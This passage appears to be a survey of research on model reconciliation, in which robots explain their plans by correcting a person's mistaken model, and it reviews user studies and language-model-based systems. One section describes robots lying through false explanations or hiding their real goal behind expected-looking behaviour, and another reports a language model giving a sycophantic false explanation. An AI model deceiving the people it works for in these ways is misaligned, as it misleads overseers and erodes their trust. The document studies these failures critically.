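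In *Planning with mental models*, Sreedharan, Chakraborti and colleagues (2024) made explaining a step in the plan, so the robot produces a "self-explaining plan". They could then use ordinary planning techniques to find the best balance between explaining and acting as expected, without searching through all the differences between the two models. They tested the approach with people on a search-and-reconnaissance task and reported that it was useful. Self-explaining plans can be explicable but are never fully predictable, because an observer can't foresee that the robot will stop to explain.

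### What happens when explanations can be false

All these methods require corrections to be true in M^R, but a false correction can make a plan look optimal just as well as a true one. Chakraborti and Kambhampati's *(How) Can AI Bots Lie?* examines what happens without this requirement.

In Chakraborti and Kambhampati's example, a supervisor asks a robot inside a damaged building for a photo of the swimming pool. The supervisor's map shows direct paths from the engine room, but the robot goes through the pump and fan room because there is rubble in two places. An honest explanation has to mention both places. A dishonest robot can explain its route with one false statement, for instance that there is no door between the engine room and the pool. Chakraborti and Kambhampati call this a lie of omission, because the robot denies something in its own model. The robot could also invent rubble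 in the doorway, which they call a lie of commission.

It makes sense that the lies are shorter. Dropping the truth requirement adds possible explanations without removing any, so the shortest explanation can only get shorter or stay the same length. With no restriction on what it says, the robot can also persuade the supervisor that a poor plan is the best one available.

Chakraborti and Kambhampati argue that lying is computationally harder than telling the truth. An honest robot searches only combinations of the real differences between the models, while a dishonest one can also change statements on which the models agree or invent new ones. But the larger search space also contains more answers, which weakens the argument. A robot willing to say anything could claim that every other route is blocked. Finding a lie that was also short and believable would be harder. Sheng, Bercher and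 Sreedharan took up the question in their 2026 ICAPS workshop paper, *How Hard Is It to Lie in Model Reconciliation?* The answer affects how far to rely on the difficulty of lying as a safeguard.

Robots built this way would tell such lies only if a designer programmed them to. A designer might want to because a lie is easier to explain or helps the team. Chakraborti and Kambhampati compare this with medicine, where doctors once deceived patients for the patients' own good but have done so less over time, partly because it erodes trust. When treatment failed after such deception, courts almost always ruled against the doctor for not obtaining proper consent. Chakraborti and Kambhampati conclude that designers should either leave deception out or get people's consent to it beforehand.

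Requiring true corrections prevents both kinds of lie, but the robot may still pass on mistakes in M^R or leave things out. A minimal explanation corrects only the misconceptions that affect whether the plan looks optimal, even when the robot knows about others. The supervisor might later use the same faulty map to send a rescuer towards rubble that the robot had already found. Chakraborti and Kambhampati identify these omissions as the only form of deception that existing methods produce without anyone programming it.

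Explicable behaviour can mislead people even when the robot explains nothing. In another version of the pool story, the robot drives over the rubble along the route the supervisor expects. The supervisor sees nothing odd, but the robot's real goal is to relax by the pool. Planners can also do the opposite of legible planning and choose actions that keep several goals likely, or that make a decoy look more likely than the real goal. The robot makes no statements in these cases, so checking its statements would not reveal the deception.

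## Tests with people and human models that are not known

The methods described so far assume that correcting M^H changes what a person thinks of a plan, and that the robot knows M^H. In 2019, Chakraborti and colleagues presented two studies that tested the first assumption in a simulated search-and-rescue mission. Sreedharan and colleagues described the studies again in 2021, with a list of hypotheses and outcomes.

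### Explaining a plan to a teammate with a faulty map

In the first study, students played the robot. Each saw the true map of a damaged building with a plan drawn on it, next to a teammate's faulty map. They had to convince the teammate that the plan worked and was the best one by marking changes on the faulty map. Each participant explained 12 plans. Twelve participants had no further instructions, while ten others also had to use as little information as they thought necessary. The researchers excluded five more people who had misunderstood the task.

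The researchers expected people to explain plans through differences between the maps, to prefer complete explanations to plan patches, and to leave out irrelevant details. The first two predictions held, but the third failed. Most participants gave the teammate every difference (a model patch explanation), but when instructed to be brief, most produced minimally complete explanations (MCEs). The researchers suggest that participants listed every difference because the full lists were short and nobody was in a hurry.

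People can evidently pick out the corrections that matter when told to, but this doesn't show that they would do so unprompted. The instructions also made the other two predictions more likely to hold. Participants had been shown how to mark map changes, so it isn't surprising that they explained plans that way. They also had to show that the plan was optimal, which a plan patch often can't do. The researchers acknowledged the first point and said they had taken model differences as their starting point.

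Most participants agreed that map corrections were necessary, but they were less sure that corrections were enough. Many went beyond the instructions and added written notes. Some compared the plan's cost with that of other routes, and some argued against one particular alternative. In *How Humans Explain the Difference in the Quality of Plans*, Krarup, Coles and colleagues (2026) asked participants to explain why some plans were better than others, and found that people used abstractions, which leave out details of the problem. An MCE, by contrast, leaves out whole facts but states the rest in full detail.

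### Judging the robot's plan

In the second study, 27 people played the commander. They saw the robot's plan on each of 12 maps, any of which might be out of date, and had to say whether it was the best plan or merely one that worked. A correct answer earned 50 points and a wrong one lost 20. They could give up 5 points for an explanation or skip the map. The researchers also warned of a 400-point penalty for accepting a plan that couldn't be carried out, although they included no such plan. High scorers doubled their $10 fee.

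Participants who asked about the robot's optimal plan randomly received an MCE, a model patch or a plan patch. Chakraborti and colleagues report that they were "overwhelmingly able to identify the correct choice". The best evidence comes from the few maps where a better route still seemed open after the plan patch. The plan was optimal on the robot's own map, but participants correctly judged that on the corrected map it worked but wasn't the best, so they were evidently reasoning from the corrections rather than just trusting the robot.

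The theory was worse at predicting when people would want an explanation. Participants asked for one about a third of the time when the plan was already optimal on their map, and only about 60% of the time when it wasn't. Sreedharan and colleagues put this down partly to the scoring, which rewarded caution, and partly to people's limited ability to work out the best plan. Participants also seemed to fall into two groups, one much more cautious than the other, so a robot that weighs explaining against complying can't use the same weight for everyone.

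The study had no comparison group without access to explanations, and its accuracy figures cover only people who asked for an explanation. The reported counts are also puzzling, because 27 people with 12 maps each would give 324 cases, but Chakraborti and colleagues report 382 that required explanations and another 65 with plans that partly or fully matched expectations.

The biggest limitation of both studies is that only the maps differed. A map correction can be marked on a picture, where a lower-cost plan usually appears as a shorter line. It is harder to see what follows from learning that tucking an arm also lowers the torso. Sreedharan and colleagues mention later tests of variants of the method in logistics, travel and warehouse tasks, but these two studies provide little evidence on mistaken beliefs about actions, costs or goals.

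### Explaining to every possible listener

In both studies the researchers drew the two maps, so they knew exactly what the listener had wrong. A real robot rarely has this information, which is the main objection to model reconciliation. Sreedharan and colleagues reply that the robot may at least be able to identify which of the person's beliefs it is unsure about. It can then mark each statement in M^H as certain or possible. With k possible statements, the person might have any of 2^k models.

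In their example, a robot doesn't know whether the commander thinks two particular paths are usable, whether she knows that its hands don't work, or whether she knows that clearing rubble takes a hand. That makes 16 possible human models. The robot could look for an MCE for each one, but explanations found separately may not work together. Instead it looks for a single conformant explanation, a set of corrections that makes the plan optimal in all 16. More generally, the robustness of an explanation E is the total probability of the models in which it works:

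R(E) = Σ P(Mᵢ), over every possible model Mᵢ in which the plan is optimal after E.

A conformant explanation has R(E) = 1.

The robot only has to check two of the possible models, because they bound the rest. The most permissive model contains every possible starting fact and every possible helpful effect, but none of the possible preconditions, harmful effects or extra goals. The least permissive model is the reverse. Any plan that works in one of the possible models also works in the most permissive one, so if the robot's plan is optimal there, no other model can contain a better plan. If the robot's plan also works in the least permissive model, it works in all of them and is therefore optimal in all of them. Only the first check needs an optimal planner, since the second just follows the plan step by step.

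| Possible human models | Separate searches (seconds) | Search with two bounds (seconds) |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 10.95 | 11.11 |
| 4 | 41.71 | 37.01 |
| 8 | 195.81 | 117.26 |
| 16 | 936.30 | 291.88 |

The same method works for several listeners at once. If a commander outside and a rescuer inside have different maps, the robot treats the statements they disagree on as possible but not certain, and finds one explanation that satisfies both.

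### Asking first

A conformant explanation may tell people things they already know, as when the robot in the example tells the commander that clearing rubble takes a hand. Sreedharan and colleagues warn that such redundancy could annoy people and reduce their trust. They propose conditional explanations instead, in which the robot asks about beliefs it is unsure the person holds before correcting them. If it asks whether the commander knows that a certain path has collapsed and she says yes, the robot's plan may already be optimal in every model that remains, in which case it can stop there.

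To plan the conversation, the robot searches a tree in which each question has a "yes" branch and a "no" branch. A strict search would often avoid questions, because after an unlucky answer the robot can still have to give the full conformant explanation, having also asked a question. Sreedharan and colleagues therefore gave less weight to the branch that required more communication, so that the robot would risk asking questions for the chance of a shorter conversation.

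In their tests, asking questions usually didn't make the conversation shorter. They ran 30 problems from three standard domains, with three doubtful statements in each. Adding up the questions and corrections in their results shows that the conditional version was longer than the conformant explanation in 19 problems, equally long in seven and shorter in four. Whether that matters depends on how much easier a question is than an unnecessary correction, which they didn't test with people. A third version guesses what the person believes, finds an explanation and then checks its guesses. It produced its first explanation in under 30 seconds on every problem, while each of the other two methods took nearly half an hour on the hardest one. However, its conversations were often longer.

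All three versions need the person's real model to be among the possibilities. If the commander has a mistaken belief that none of the possible models includes, even a conformant explanation may fail.

### Starting with no human model

In *On Model Reconciliation* (Ho and Tran, 2022), the robot starts without any M^H and discovers the person's mistakes through dialogue. The robot proposes its plan. The person can accept it, object that they already knew one of the corrections, say which step fails and why, or offer a shorter plan. If the person offers a shorter plan, the robot checks it in its own model, finds out why it fails and proposes a correction.

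Suppose block a is on block b, and the goal is to have b on a. The robot plans to lift a off b, put a down, pick up b and stack it on a. The person replies that the robot could just stack b on a. The robot explains that it must be holding b first. The person then suggests picking up b and stacking it, and the robot explains that it can't pick up b while another block is on top. Now the person agrees. They still have a third mistaken belief, about lifting one block off another, but it doesn't affect this plan and the robot never discovers it.

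Ho and Tran assume that both sides share a vocabulary, communicate perfectly and tell the truth. In tests on 12 problems with six kinds of error, the two sides agreed within seven rounds, in anywhere from two seconds to more than an hour. A program played the person and could say exactly which condition made a step fail. If it had no objection to the corrections and the robot's plan worked in its model, it computed an optimal plan to check for a shorter one. The map study suggests that people are less thorough, since they often accepted or rejected a plan without asking about a better route they could have found. Someone who wrongly accepts the robot's first proposal ends the dialogue before any correction.

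People may also be unsure of their own beliefs. In *Model Reconciliation via Cost-Optimal Explanations in Probabilistic Logic Programming* (2025), Tang, Vasileiou and colleagues gave both the agent and the person probabilities instead of fixed facts. Suppose the agent thinks the ground is wet because rain and a running sprinkler each have a probability of 0.7. Its most probable wet scenario includes both and has a probability of 0.49, while the dry scenario has 0.09. The person knows only about rain and gives it 0.3, so they consider dry ground more probable, at 0.7. The agent can raise the person's probability of rain to 0.7, which takes one change, or tell them about the sprinkler, which takes two.

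Tang and colleagues estimated the cost to a listener of each type of change in an explanation by asking 100 participants to choose between pairs of explanations from a warehouse robot. The estimated costs were 0.87 for adding a fact, 0.98 for changing a probability, 1.02 for adding a rule and 1.15 for removing one. The differences are small, and the study measured people's preferences rather than their understanding.

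Comparing single scenarios can also give a wrong estimate of what a person expects. If a person believes that wet ground has three independent possible causes, each with a probability of 40%, the chance of wet ground is 78%. But the most probable single scenario, at 21.6%, is that none of the causes occurs and the ground is dry, so the method would treat the person as expecting dry ground. Tang and colleagues' method accounts for a person's uncertainty about the world, but its search takes the person's model as given, so it doesn't account for the robot's uncertainty about that model.

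### Inferring the mismatch from a question

Language models offer a way round much of this, because a person's question often reveals what they believe. Someone who asks a robot why it can't pick up the greenish cup evidently thinks it can see one. *Model Reconciliation through Explainability and Collaborative Recovery in Assistive Robotics*, from January 2026, builds on this idea with a robot arm mounted on a wheelchair. A language model extracts the object and the action from the question, and the system then makes up to four checks:

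1. Does the robot know this kind of object at all?
2. Can it already do what the person asked about?
3. Has it located such an object in the room?
4. Is a missing precondition blocking the action? If not, the robot hasn't learned to do it.

The search stops at the first check that accounts for the question, and the language model puts the answer into words. The robot doesn't need a full M^H because it uses only the one belief behind the question.

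*Model Reconciliation through Explainability and Collaborative Recovery in Assistive Robotics* reports tests on 40 recorded situations, each run three times. The system was right every time about objects the robot hadn't located, and 78.8% of the time about missing preconditions. Many of the errors came from odd names in the robot's database. The system sometimes mistook a cabinet listed as "ikea_bagganas" for an IKEA bag. Adding a short dictionary of such names raised the accuracy to 92.4%. The same language model did considerably worse when given only the camera image and general background, so much of the content came from the robot's own model.

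One of the researchers and the language model itself graded the answers. Their grades agreed closely, but neither grader was independent of the system. The researchers also operated the real robot themselves and left a user study for later.

### Better conversation, similar plans

Fouilhé and colleagues tested their conversational system with 131 people in a study published in March 2026. Participants had 15 minutes to plan a family's afternoon by finding the most valuable combination of 19 possible goals, which had 224 minimal conflicts between them. Half used the language models and could type questions freely or pick from suggestions. The other half chose from a fixed menu of questions and received template answers.

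The conversational group averaged 20.8 points out of 27 and the template group 20.5, a difference that wasn't statistically significant. Ten of the 66 people in the conversational group found the best combination, as did nine of the 65 in the template group. But the conversational group rated the explanations significantly more helpful. They also asked half as many questions, though the software often turned one question into several queries.

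Within the conversational group, people who asked more questions tended to score higher. The explanations may have helped them, or more engaged participants may have both asked more and planned better. Both groups received explanations of goal conflicts, so the study compared ways of delivering explanations and did not test whether explanations help. It also did not use a human model.

Language models can also reintroduce false explanations, which model reconciliation was supposed to exclude. Its corrections must be true in M^R, but a language model can turn a true correction into a false sentence, or skip the correction and make something up. *Constraint Reasoning and Large Language Models Join Forces* (2026) gives an example from October 2026 in which a user asks why a degree plan doesn't put Programming Fundamentals in semester 3. The language model gives a false explanation, which the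 paper attributes to sycophancy, the tendency to avoid contradicting the user. Sycophancy is a serious fault in an explainer meant to correct the user's mistakes.

Checking the translation is therefore as important as checking the plan. Fouilhé and colleagues found that their system interpreted 91 of 100 sampled questions correctly, but they didn't measure whether its summaries of the answers were accurate. Kambhampati argued in 2025 that the text a model produces before its answer should not be read as its reasoning. If he is right, reading that text is no substitute for these checks. Hopkins, Vasileiou and Sreedharan addressed the wider question in *Can LLMs Explain Plans Well?*, a 2026 ICAPS workshop paper.

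### When the robot is the one that is wrong

An explanation is no use if M^R, the robot's model, is wrong. Sreedharan and colleagues concede that this model may not match reality, and that a longer dialogue might have to correct the robot instead of the person. In the wheelchair system, the user can make such corrections. If the robot says it can't open a drawer because the drawer is already open, the user can answer that it is closed, and the robot changes its model. If the user insists that an object is there, the system runs a second check for it in the camera image and may suggest moving the wheelchair for a better view.

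This suits a user who can see the drawer. It would be riskier with the commander outside the damaged building, because the commander's confident belief that the corridor is clear would overwrite what the robot had observed. Once either side can correct the other, the system needs some way to decide whose information to use when they disagree.

Moorman, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Bi-Directional Mental Model Reconciliation for Human-Robot Interaction with Large Language Models*, assume that neither side starts with the full picture. A conversation begins when the person interrupts or when the robot sees them do something it didn't predict. A language model then decides which side is missing a fact. The robot either updates its planning model or tells the person the fact and asks them to repeat it back. The aim is to minimise

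d(π^H(R), π^R) + d(π^R(H), π^H),

where π^R and π^H are what the robot and the person will actually do, π^H(R) is what the person expects of the robot, and π^R(H) is what the robot expects of the person. Each d measures how far an expectation is from the real behaviour.

This measures how well the two sides predict each other, not whether they are right. A robot and a commander who both wrongly believe a corridor is clear would score perfectly until they found it blocked. Moorman and colleagues proposed an experiment in which a person and a robot prepare a dinner party, but reported no results. Both sides would begin with true but incomplete information, so pooling all the facts would give the right answer. The experiment wouldn't test what happens when the two sides contradict each other.

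A wrong goal is harder to detect than a wrong fact, because a camera can't show what the person wanted. The wheelchair project left mismatched goals to future work. Mechergui and Sreedharan's *Expectation Alignment* (2024) treats the person's expectations as evidence about the goal. People choose a reward for a robot because they expect it to produce certain behaviour. If the best behaviour under that reward violates their expectations, the reward may be misspecified. Suppose the commander wants the stairs kept free for rescuers but has rewarded the robot only for speed. If the commander is surprised when the robot plans a route up the stairs, that is a reason to change the reward.

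But surprise alone doesn't show whether the robot or the commander needs correcting. The commander is just as surprised when the robot avoids a corridor full of rubble, and in that case the robot's reward is fine and the commander's map is wrong. To tell the two cases apart, the robot has to find out whether the commander would still object after hearing about the rubble.
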